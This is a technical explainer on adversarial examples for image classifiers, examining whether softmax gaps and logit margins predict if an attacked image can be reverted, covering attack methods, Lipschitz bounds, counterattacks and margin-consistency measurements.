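# Do softmax gaps predict whether an adversarial example can be reverted?

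## Softmax gaps, adversarial examples and what reverting means

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or the thousand object categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier picks a wrong class. Neural networks that recognise speech are also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

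For many adversarial examples, a small further change makes the classifier go back to its earlier answer, but others withstand such changes. A defender with a suspicious input would like to know which kind it is, and the easiest evidence to get is the classifier's output, a list of probabilities with one for each class. If the gap between the top two probabilities is small, perhaps the attack only just succeeded and a small change would undo it. The questions are how well this guess holds and whether a small gap can also reveal that someone tampered with the input.

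### From logits to probabilities

A neural network classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_M)], for M classes.

The outputs lie between zero and one and add up to one. People usually call the largest of them the classifier's confidence, as Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) note in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading for Evaluating the Strength of Adversarial Examples*. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. Take an input for which a three-class network produces logits of 5, 3 and 0:

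| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 148.41 | 0.8756 |
| B | 3 | 20.09 | 0.1185 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0059 |

The *softmax gap* is the largest probability minus the second largest, here 0.8756 − 0.1185 = 0.7571. The *logit margin* is the same subtraction done on the logits, 5 − 3 = 2. The *pairwise margin* is the top class's logit minus the logit of the *original class*, the one the network predicted before the attack. It is 2 if the original class was B and 5 if it was C, in which case the original class is much further behind the top class than the runner-up is.

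A defender can compute the softmax gap and the logit margin from the model's output. The pairwise margin requires the original class, which the defender doesn't know, so only an experimenter who kept the clean image can compute it. The softmax gap and the logit margin usually move together, but logits of 5, 2.9 and 2.9 give a larger logit margin than the example above (2.1) and a smaller softmax gap (0.70), because the third class takes a substantial share of the probability. The *input margin* is the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class. Unlike the other three quantities, it is a distance between images, and it also depends on how steeply the logits change as the pixels change.

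### Where the attacks stop

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts a particular one. Either way, the input has to cross a decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie for the top logit and the softmax gap is therefore zero. Beyond the boundary the gap generally grows again, now in favour of the wrong class, so its final size depends heavily on where the attack stops.

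*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters an image in a single step. It moves every pixel by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss (the error score that training reduces). The method does not check how far past the decision boundary this step goes. With ε = 0.25, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of its images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

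*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) split that step into many small ones. Its basic iterative method (BIM) recomputes the direction at each step and clips the image so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. The paper used enough steps for the image to reach the edge of this allowed region, regardless of where the decision boundary was. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, but usually starts from a random point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the loss under PGD rose and levelled off after a few steps, at far higher values on ordinary networks than on networks trained to resist attack. In their standard form, all of these methods push the image past the decision boundary.

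DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change that works. DeepFool treats the boundaries around an image as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. Because the procedure often ends exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, multiplied the total change by 1.02 to get across. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimise the size of the change plus a weighted penalty. For a target class t the penalty is

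f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)_i : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)_t , −κ ),

where Z(x′)_i is the logit of class i for the altered image x′. The penalty falls as the target class pulls ahead of its closest rival and goes flat once the lead reaches κ, after which only the size of the change is left to minimise. This κ is the *confidence parameter*. It is a minimum logit margin for the wrong class, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used attack toolkit, defines it in the same way.

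Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main results, which gives images that only just change class. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that a further slight perturbation may then undo the attack. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that higher values of κ generally produce examples further from the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner also found that as they raised κ from 0 to 20, the share of their MNIST examples that fooled a second, separately trained network rose steadily to nearly 100%.

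The confidence parameter κ translates directly into a softmax gap. If every class except the top two has negligible probability, a logit margin of m gives a gap of tanh(m/2), and if other classes have more probability, the gap is smaller. The gap is therefore 0 at κ = 0, about 0.76 at κ = 2 and about 0.99 at κ = 5. At κ = 20 it differs from 1 by about four parts in a billion. The softmax gap therefore barely changes over most of the range an attacker can choose from, while the logit margin keeps growing.

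Attacks with the same name can stop at different distances from the decision boundary, because experimenters change the settings. Worzyk and Kramer (2018), in *Properties of adv−1*, gradually raised the step size of FGSM and kept the smallest one that worked, so the attack stopped near the boundary. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, ran an untargeted FGSM on AlexNet, an early deep network that had been trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The wrong class received an average probability of only 0.48.

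BIM varies just as much. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) ran it at the default settings of Foolbox, another attack library, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Fooling the classifier took an average change of 0.270 in Euclidean length. Changing the label again with a second round of BIM took only about 0.0008, because the examples had stopped almost on the boundary. Such differences may explain much of why published return rates for BIM (the share of adversarial examples that go back to their original class after a second perturbation) range from under 1% to nearly 100%.

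### Three meanings of "revert"

An adversarial example reverts, in the most literal sense, when a second perturbation changes its class back. Worzyk and Kramer ran ordinary attacks on images that were already adversarial and counted how many returned to the correct class. Morimoto and colleagues call the same goal rectification. They keep perturbing the image to lower the classifier's confidence in its current label until the label changes, then take the new label as the original one.

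Their argument for why this should work also shows when it should fail. If an attack has found the smallest change δ that crosses the boundary, then the image x + (1 − μ)δ, with μ barely above zero, is back in the original class. The defender does not know δ, but if only the current and original classes have sizeable logits and the network is close to linear nearby, the direction that lowers the current class's logit also leads back to the original class. The argument fails if a third class has a high logit, or if the boundary is far away or has a complicated shape.

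The second change can also be an ordinary transformation. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed the printouts with a phone. They measured the "destruction rate", which is the fraction of images that the classifier got right again after the transformation, out of those it got right before the attack and wrong after it.

"Revert" can also mean that a defence restores the input before the network classifies it. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) propose such a defence in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*. Cropped and recoloured copies of one photograph normally produce similar features inside a network, but an attack on the class label weakens that similarity, even though the attacker didn't target it. The paper's "reverse attack" searches for a small perturbation that restores the similarity, without using any label.

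Studies of such defences usually report robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the defended classifier gets right under attack. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) reports 67.0% for this defence against attacks prepared on the undefended classifier, close to the 67.79% in the original work. This figure is not a return rate, because the attack suite outputs the original image whenever it finds no successful perturbation, so the 67.0% includes images that were never made adversarial.

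Recent work on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions, falls between these two meanings because it applies a second perturbation with the aim of restoring the image. A counterattack is usually an attack that the defender runs on an input to see how easily its class changes, and to which class. The counterattack in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) does not use classes. It perturbs the incoming image to move CLIP's internal representation of it as far as possible from where it started. A follow-up, *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026), describes the aim as steering the image away from corrupted representations towards more reliable ones.

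Li and colleagues use "reversibility" to mean how accurately one can infer the original class from the classifier's output on the adversarial example. This inference does not alter the image. If most images that the classifier labels "8" after a given attack were originally "3", then "3" is a good guess for the original class of the next image labeled "8".

They also distinguish the original class from the *true class*, the correct label of the picture. The difference is small for digits. But on the 365 kinds of scene, their best network labeled only 54.25% of clean images correctly, so a perfect reversal would still leave nearly half with a wrong label. Worzyk and Kramer, and Morimoto and colleagues, avoided the issue by accepting only images that the classifier got right to begin with.

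### Reversal and detection

Detection means deciding whether someone tampered with an input, while reversal means assuming they did and trying to recover the original class. Worzyk and Kramer treated the two separately in a single experiment. They used the size of the second perturbation to identify adversarial images and the class it led to for recovering the original. Morimoto and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with a tampered stop sign. If a car detects the tampering and ignores the sign, it won't stop, but if it brakes for every tampered sign, it will sometimes brake at a speed limit sign. Their method treats every input as adversarial, so it needs a detector in front of it; otherwise it would move clean images away from their correct labels.

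A softmax gap could separate adversarial inputs from clean ones and still not predict which adversarial inputs will revert, because that prediction requires the gap to differ among the adversarial inputs. Suppose an attack always stops at a gap of 0.01 and clean images always have gaps above 0.9. The gap would then detect the attack perfectly, but it would be no help in predicting which examples will revert, because it is the same for all of them.

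### What it would take to predict reliably

A simple rule predicts that an adversarial example will revert if its softmax gap is below a cut-off, such as 0.5. The *true positive rate* is the share of reverting examples with gaps below the cut-off, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-reverting examples with gaps below it. Raising the cut-off can raise both rates and never lowers either. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, summarises performance across all cut-offs. It equals the chance that a random reverting example has a smaller gap than a random non-reverting one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

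For detectors, attacked inputs are the positive cases and clean inputs are the negative cases. The false positive rate needs separate attention when attacks are rare. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are attacks, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 9 of them and raises about 500 false alarms.

*Rank correlation* suits outcomes that vary by degree, such as how large a second perturbation an example needs before it reverts. It ranks the values in each of two lists and measures how well the rankings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

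A good result on any of these measures counts only if the score comes from the adversarial input alone, with no clean image or original class for comparison, and ranks examples by reversibility within a single attack. Pooling attacks can make the gap look predictive even if it has no predictive value within each attack. For example, if 100 Carlini–Wagner examples all had a gap of 0.01 and 95 reverted, while 100 BIM examples all had a gap of 0.99 and 5 reverted, the pooled AUROC would be 0.95. Within each attack it would be 0.5, because the gap differs only between attacks.

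The ranking, and any cut-off based on it, must also carry over to other attacks and other models. Logits have no common scale, so a margin of 5 can be large on one network and trivial on another. Carlini and Wagner examined defensive distillation, a training method that was meant to resist attacks and that inflates the logits as a side effect. The absolute values of a network's logits summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and to 482 with it. Yet they found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between the strength of distillation and the average distance to an adversarial example.

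Finally, the score has to remain reliable under an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detection methods they examined by building new loss functions for the attack. Mao and colleagues argue that their defence forces a trade-off on the attacker, because keeping an image's features natural weakens the attack on its label. The softmax gap forces a weaker trade-off. An attacker who wants a large gap can raise the attack's confidence parameter, which makes the change to the image somewhat larger. An attacker who wants a small gap on an example that is hard to undo can try to raise two wrong classes together. For example, if the two wrong classes have logits of 5 and 4.9 and the original class has a logit of 0, the logit margin is 0.1 but the pairwise margin is 5.

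## What theory says about a gap and the distance to another class

The input margin depends on how close the logits are and how fast they change as the image changes. In a linear classifier, that rate is constant, so the logits and weights give the exact distance to every other class. In a deep network, the rate varies with the image, and the logits give at best a lower bound.

### The linear case

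A linear classifier computes the logit of class k as z_k = w_k·x + b_k, where x is the input, w_k is a list of weights and b_k is a constant. Suppose it predicts class a. The inputs where a ties with another class k form a flat surface, and the distance from x to that surface is

distance = (z_a − z_k) / ‖w_a − w_k‖,

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, also known as the ℓ2 norm. The numerator is how far class k is behind, and the denominator is how much of that deficit one unit of movement can remove. The smallest of these distances, over all classes k other than a, is the input margin. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built DeepFool on this formula.

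With only two classes, there is one boundary and one slope, so the input margin is the logit margin m divided by a constant. The softmax gap, tanh(m/2), increases with m, so it ranks inputs perfectly by their distance from the boundary.

A third class is enough to break the ranking. Take inputs with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the logits

z_A = x₁ + 5x₂ − 2, z_B = 5x₂ − 2, z_C = x₁ − 2.

At the point (2, 1) the logits are 5, 3 and 0, as in the earlier worked example, and the softmax gap is 0.757. The distances come out as follows:

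| Rival class | Logits behind A | ‖w_A − w_k‖ | Distance | Nearest tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | (0, 1) |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1 | (2, 0) |

Class C has the lowest logit but is the closest class, because the logit difference between A and C shrinks five times as fast per unit of movement as the difference between A and B. The softmax gap compares only A with B, so it does not reflect how close C is.

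For a deep network, the same formula applies with the gradient of the logit difference at x in place of the weight difference. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026), which studies how decision boundaries move when a network's weights are stored at lower precision, uses this ratio as a first-order distance. This distance is exact only if the gradient stays constant all the way to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that DeepFool's search is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. Any perturbation that changes the class puts an upper limit on the input margin, but a lower limit has to hold in every direction, including those no search has tried.

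### A lower bound for deep networks

The usual tool is the Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast a function can change. A network's logits are L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs,

‖z(x′) − z(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖.

Suppose the network predicts class a at x with logit margin m, and let j be any other class. If the whole list of logits moves by a length d, the difference z_a − z_j changes by at most √2·d. The worst case is that z_a falls by d/√2, z_j rises by d/√2 and the other logits stay where they are. A perturbation δ moves the logits by at most L‖δ‖, so

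z_a − z_j at x + δ ≥ m − √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

Class a stays ahead as long as the right-hand side is positive. Therefore

input margin ≥ m / (√2 · L).

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived the first lower bounds for individual inputs. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derived bounds from Lipschitz constants and prediction margins, with a method fast enough for large networks. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), gives the general version, in which the √2 changes with the norm. It becomes 2 for perturbations measured by their largest change to any pixel.

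The bound can be very loose. In the linear example, L is about 7.1, so the bound at (2, 1) is 2/(√2 × 7.1), or about 0.2, while the true input margin is 1. The bound is loose partly because L includes the effect of input changes that raise or lower several logits together, which doesn't affect which class is predicted. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) avoids this by bounding the differences between logits directly, and only within some radius of the input. In the example, the steepest difference has slope 5, which improves the bound to 0.4.

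Even if L is known, the bound also can't show that a boundary is near: a large margin rules out a nearby boundary, but a small margin does not guarantee one. A score difference of 0.1 might stay at 0.1 for a long way in every direction. Showing that a boundary is near would require a minimum slope, and L is a maximum. Brau and colleagues describe *signed distance classifiers*, which are designed to keep the slope of the score at exactly 1, so that the certificate (the guaranteed distance) equals the true distance. Ordinary training does not produce this property.

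For an adversarial image, this means that a large enough logit margin guarantees that no second perturbation below a certain size will revert it, while a small margin gives no guarantee either way. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network misclassifies an image with high confidence, the certificate only guarantees the same wrong prediction for nearby images.

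Without a value for L, a margin gives no lower bound on the distance to another class. Brau and colleagues compared two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. A ResNet-56, a standard deep network, had a logit margin of 10.2, but its decision boundary was within about 0.07 of the image. A network built to have L = 1 had a margin of only 0.34, which corresponds to a certified radius of about 0.24. The second network's boundary was therefore at least three times farther away, even though its margin was thirty times smaller.

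Finding L for an ordinary network is hard. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid value, but usually one so large that the guaranteed distance is close to zero. Attention layers, the main component of transformer networks, have no finite constant over unrestricted inputs. Deciding exactly whether any change within a fixed distance alters the prediction is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method is fast on every large case. Underestimating L is worse than overestimating it, because the guaranteed distance can then be too large. Brau and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a flawed certifier rated a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that distance.

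The alternative is to build L into the network's design. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such designs to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. In all other networks, logit margins may still rank inputs by distance, a property researchers call margin consistency, but this has to be measured rather than proved.

The softmax gap has a bound of its own. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that softmax at least halves any movement of the logits. The probabilities of an L-Lipschitz network therefore move at a rate of at most L/2, and the same steps as before give, for a softmax gap s,

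input margin ≥ √2 · s / L.

Because s cannot exceed 1, this bound never rises above about 1.41/L, however confident the network is. Converting the gap back into a logit margin m first gives a better bound. Since s is at most tanh(m/2), m is at least 2·artanh(s), where artanh is the inverse of tanh, and the bound becomes √2·artanh(s)/L. For a gap of 0.9999, that is about 7/L. But as s approaches 1, the conversion depends on the small difference between s and 1, which is eventually lost to rounding.

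### How large a margin a bounded attack can reach

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, apply the Lipschitz condition to the clean image and the adversarial image together. Write q(x) for the logit margin at the clean image x and q(x̂) for the logit margin at the adversarial image x̂ = x + δ, each measured for the class that the network predicts there. Their lemma is

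q(x̂) ≤ c · L · ‖δ‖ − q(x), with c = √2 in the ℓ2 norm.

To derive the lemma, let y be the class at x and j the class at x̂, and consider the difference z_j − z_y. At the clean image, y leads every other class by at least q(x), so the difference is at most −q(x). At the adversarial image, j leads every other class by at least q(x̂), so the difference is at least q(x̂). The difference therefore rises by at least q(x) + q(x̂) between the two images. The Lipschitz condition limits this rise to √2·L·‖δ‖, and rearranging gives the lemma.

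Geometrically, the prediction cannot change within a ball of radius q(x)/(√2·L) around the clean image, and the wrong prediction cannot change within a ball of radius q(x̂)/(√2·L) around the adversarial image. The two balls belong to different classes, so they cannot overlap, and their radii add up to at most ‖δ‖.

If L = 1 and the attack has size 0.5, the clean and adversarial margins can add up to at most 0.707. An image with a clean margin of 0.5 can then have an adversarial margin of at most 0.207. If the clean margin is above 0.707, no adversarial example of that size exists. An attack of limited size therefore cannot produce a confident wrong answer on an image with a large clean margin.

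A defender does not know q(x), but q(x) is never negative, so every successful attack of size ε or less ends with a margin of at most √2·L·ε. Rejecting every input with a margin at or below that value catches all of these attacks, regardless of how the attacker found them or what the attacker knows about the defence. It also rejects clean inputs with small margins.

On an ordinary network, the detector can reject every image, including clean ones. The ResNet-56's margin fell by 10.2 logits over a distance of 0.07, so √2·L is at least 146. For attacks of size 0.5, the cut-off would be at least 73, so the detector would reject the clean image, whose margin was only 10.2.

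Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating L near each input. They run PGD from the input, stop if the label changes, and divide the fall in the margin by the distance moved. Their guarantee then holds only where the estimate is at least as large as the slope between the clean image and the adversarial one. Checking that condition requires the clean image, which an experimenter may have kept but a defender with a live input doesn't have.

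The lemma is more useful for detecting adversarial images than for predicting whether they can be reverted. It sets an upper limit on their margins, but doesn't rank the images below that limit by how easily they revert. Zhang and colleagues don't try to recover the original class, and their detector only rejects the input.

### Rescaling changes the gap and not the decision

Multiplying every logit of a network by the same positive number λ doesn't change which logit is largest at any input, so the predictions and boundaries stay the same. An adversarial example is therefore as easy to revert as before, but the softmax gap changes at every input where it was not zero. Nair calls λ the inverse temperature. A larger λ concentrates the probability on the top class, and a smaller one spreads it out.

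Engineers sometimes deliberately rescale a network's logits. Temperature scaling divides them by a constant so that the network's confidence better matches its accuracy. Khazem applied it to a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 24.57 to 3.42 percentage points. Because temperature scaling changes the softmax values, a cut-off chosen beforehand no longer has the same meaning.

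A defender could choose a new cut-off for each network, and that would be enough if rescaling preserved the order of the gaps. With two classes it does. With more it may not, as two inputs to a ten-class network show:

| Logits | Softmax gap | Gap after halving all logits |
|---|---|---|
| P: one at 4.5, nine at 0 | 0.899 | 0.459 |
| Q: one at 2.5, one at 0, eight at −10 | 0.848 | 0.548 |

P has a larger gap than Q on the original network, but a smaller one after halving the logits. This is because nine other classes share P's remaining probability, and flattening the distribution gives all nine more, while only one other class has much probability in Q. If P reverts and Q does not, the rule "smaller gaps revert" is wrong about this pair on the original network and right about it on the rescaled one, even though the two networks classify every image identically.

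Logit margins don't have this defect, because halving all of them preserves their order. The Lipschitz bound doesn't change either, since m and L shrink together. But margins still have no common scale across networks. *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a training method that looks for predictions close to a boundary, therefore defines "close" by a quantile of each model's own margins, such as the lowest tenth, instead of a fixed number.

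### The nearest boundary may lead to a third class

A counterattack can change an adversarial image's label without restoring the original one. In the linear example, suppose the clean image is at (−0.5, 1) and is classified as B, with a logit of 3 against 2.5 for A. An attack moves it along x₁ to (2, 1), where the label is A. From there, B is 2 units away but C is only 1, so a counterattack that looks for the smallest change ends in C.

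If both images move up to x₂ = 3, the clean image is still in B, and the same attack takes it to (2, 3), where the logits are 15, 13 and 0. B is again 2 units away but C is now 3, so the smallest counterattack restores the original class.

| Adversarial image | Logit margin | Pairwise margin | Softmax gap | Nearest other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.757 | C |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 2 | 0.762 | B, the original |

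The two images have the same logit margin, the same pairwise margin and almost the same softmax gap, but only the one with the slightly larger gap reverts. Morimoto and colleagues assumed, in arguing for rectification, that no third class has a sizeable logit. Here C has by far the smallest logit at (2, 1), yet the image still ends up in C because C's logit catches up with the others so quickly.

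How far the attack overshoots the boundary also matters. If it had stopped just past the boundary, at (0.1, 1), B would have been 0.1 away and C still 1 away, so the counterattack would have returned the example to its original class. The softmax gap there is 0.05. A very small gap can therefore be a good sign if the attack barely crossed the original boundary, but it is a poor sign if two wrong classes are nearly tied.

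The lower bound for reaching the original class uses the pairwise margin instead of the logit margin. Any second perturbation that restores the original class must be at least as large as the pairwise margin divided by √2·L. The pairwise margin is never smaller than the logit margin and can be much larger.

### A way back always exists

Subtracting the attack's perturbation δ from an adversarial image restores the original class, however large the softmax gap is. If the attack changed the image by 0.3, a second change of 0.3 can undo it, whether the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.51 or 0.999999.

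The way back is usually shorter than the attack itself, ‖δ‖, because the clean image lies some distance r from the nearest other class. A straight path from the adversarial image to the clean one therefore enters the original class after at most ‖δ‖ − r. In the example with L = 1, an attack of size 0.5 and a clean softmax gap of 0.5, r is at least 0.354, so the way back is at most 0.146. For attacks of equal size, this upper limit is smaller for images that were harder to fool.

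Reversal therefore fails because the search didn't find a path or because the defender allowed too small a change. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) concludes that the boundary around natural images is close in a few directions and farther away in most. If the same is true around adversarial images, random noise will often miss a nearby boundary that a gradient-based search would find. But the gradient gives the direction in which the current class loses its lead fastest, which may not be the direction of the clean image, as the example with class C shows.

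The softmax gap can still affect a counterattack's search independently of distance. Nair's paper gives the slope of a softmax probability p with respect to its own logit as p(1 − p). With two classes, that slope is 0.105 at a logit margin of 2 and about 0.000045 at a margin of 10, so a counterattack that follows the raw gradient of the probability almost stops moving when the gap is close to 1. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient component, so the small slope doesn't affect them until the numbers round to zero. A counterattack that works on the logits avoids the problem. Some of the correlation between large gaps and failed reversals may therefore come from the defender's loss function, and that part could disappear with a better one.

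### Why Carlini–Wagner examples should revert easily

For one kind of attack, theory does promise an easy way across the boundary. Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, analyse the Carlini–Wagner attack in the ℓ2 norm with its confidence parameter set to zero. Starting from a clean image x₀ of class t, the attack minimises

F(x) = ‖x − x₀‖² + a · max( Z_t(x) − max{Z_i(x) : i ≠ t}, 0 ),

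where Z_i is the logit of class i and a is a large weight. This is the untargeted form of the attack, so the second term, the penalty, is zero once any class overtakes t.

The proof covers networks made of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of images into finitely many flat-sided regions, and the logits are linear within each region. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the attack approaches a stationary point, where the slopes of the two terms cancel.

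A successful attack must converge to a point x* on the boundary. The point cannot lie inside a wrong class, because the second term stays zero there and a small step towards x₀ would reduce the distance, the only term left. It cannot lie inside the original class, because the attack would then have failed.

In practice the attack stops after finitely many steps at some point x_k, a small distance ε from x*. The defender then runs the same attack from x_k to move it out of its current class, and stops as soon as the label changes. Rottmann and colleagues prove that this counterattack never gets farther than 3ε from x*. Once it is more than 2ε away, the distance term pulls it back towards x_k, which is within ε of x*, and the penalty term pulls it back towards x*, where the penalty is zero.

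The proof assumes that every linear region that touches the ball of radius 3ε also touches x*, that the penalty has a non-zero slope inside each region, and that the borders between regions do not run along the decision boundary. The counterattack must also use small steps and a large enough penalty weight. Rottmann and colleagues expect the conditions on slopes and borders to hold for almost any network trained by gradient descent, but whether the condition on the ball holds depends on how long the first attack ran.

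They then show that, with suitable settings, the length of the counterattack is at most eight times the distance from x_k, where the first attack ended, to its limit x*. As the first attack runs longer, this length shrinks to zero, while a clean image almost surely has a positive distance to the boundary. The length therefore separates attacked images from clean ones perfectly in the limit, with an AUROC of 1. An attacker who makes the perturbation as small as possible also makes it easier to detect.

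With a positive confidence parameter κ, the attack converges to a point where the logit margin is κ rather than zero, so the distance back to the original class is at least κ/(√2·L). Rottmann and colleagues left this case to future work, though they expected the attack to remain detectable.

With two classes, the theorem applies to reversal as well as detection, because a counterattack that moves the image out of the wrong class must return it to the original one. With more than two classes, the theorem guarantees a short counterattack but not that it leads back to the original class, although nearly all images did return in the experiments.

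Suppose that the original class and the wrong class tie at x*, and that every other class is at least g logits behind them. Under the Lipschitz condition, any of these other classes can make up at most 3√2·L·ε logits within a distance of 3ε from x*. If that is less than g, none of them can win anywhere in that ball, so the counterattack must return to the original class. The guarantee fails if three classes nearly tie at x*, or if the first attack stopped too early for ε to be small enough.

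A targeted adversarial example can fail to revert even without a near-tie. Suppose a third class lies between the original class and the attacker's target. The attack crosses the third class's region and stops just inside the target's, so the boundary behind the example is with the third class. A tiny counterattack then changes the label to the third class instead of the original class, however long the first attack ran.

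In all of these zero-confidence cases, the softmax gap at the adversarial image tends to zero, so a defender can't use it to tell which images will return to their original class. The lead of the top two classes over the third is more informative and can be computed from the same logits. It helps the defender judge whether the image could land in a third class near the boundary, but not whether the runner-up is the original class.

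## Measurements of margin against distance in trained networks

Theory does not settle whether inputs with larger logit margins lie farther from a trained network's decision boundary. Researchers can check by attacking many images, recording how far each one had to move before its predicted class changed, and comparing those distances with the logit margins.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, measured margin against distance for 32 networks on two datasets. They wanted to find clean images that an attacker could easily push into another class, without attacking each one. A defender trying to revert an adversarial image has a similar problem, since the image has to be easy to push out of its wrong class.

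### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a network *margin-consistent* if, for any two inputs, the one with the smaller logit margin also has the smaller input margin (its distance to the decision boundary).

An input is vulnerable at radius ε if its input margin is at most ε. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every radius ε, some threshold on the logit margin separates the vulnerable inputs from the rest without error.

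The first direction holds because, for any radius, the logit margin of the vulnerable image farthest from the boundary works as the cut-off. All other vulnerable images are at least as close to the boundary, so their logit margins are no larger. The remaining images are farther away, so their logit margins are larger.

Conversely, suppose ranking by margin and ranking by distance disagree about one pair of images. Image A is 0.01 from the boundary with a logit margin of 3, and image B is 0.03 away with a logit margin of 2. At a radius of 0.02 only A is vulnerable, but any margin cut-off high enough to flag A also flags B.

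The proof does not depend on logits, so the theorem also holds for the softmax gap or any other score. It does not establish whether any real network has the property. The property is also very strict, because a single misordered pair violates it at some radius. A network without it can still have a good cut-off at the one radius a defender cares about.

A Lipschitz constant does not guarantee margin consistency, because the input farther from the decision boundary can still have the smaller margin. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest a different condition. The last layer of a network is a linear classifier on features computed by the earlier layers. If the classes' weight vectors are all equally far from one another, the logit margin is proportional to the distance from the boundary in feature space. The earlier layers then only need to preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions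 that lead to the boundary.

### Results on adversarially trained networks

All 32 networks had gone through some form of adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked versions of its training images. Most came from RobustBench, a public collection of such networks. Nineteen classified CIFAR-10 images and thirteen classified CIFAR-100 images.

Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the input margin of each of the 10,000 test images with the fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack, which looks for the nearest point where the class changes. They set no limit on the size of the perturbation, which they measured by the largest change to any pixel. An attack can only overestimate the input margin, so they compared the results with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, at a radius of 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps). The robust accuracies from the two methods differed by an average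 of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100. This supports the estimates at that radius for the test set as a whole, but not for individual images.

They then computed Kendall's rank correlation between the logit margins and the input margins. This is the share of image pairs that have the same order under both margins, minus the share that have opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs have the same order under both.

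The table also includes smaller tests by Ngnawé and colleagues on 1,000 ImageNet images and on CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist changes of limited Euclidean length. The last two columns show how well the logit margin identifies vulnerable images.

| Networks | Radius | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False positive rate when catching 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 networks | 8/255 | 0.68–0.82 | 0.93–0.98 | 13–33% |
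| CIFAR-10, DI0 | 8/255 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, XU80 | 8/255 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | 8/255 | 0.74–0.85 | 0.94–0.98 | 12–30% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 10 networks | 0.5 | 0.66–0.80 | 0.96–0.99 | 6–22% |
| ImageNet, 5 networks | 4/255 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 | 25–36% |

(The text of the paper puts the highest correlation at 0.86, its table at 0.85.)

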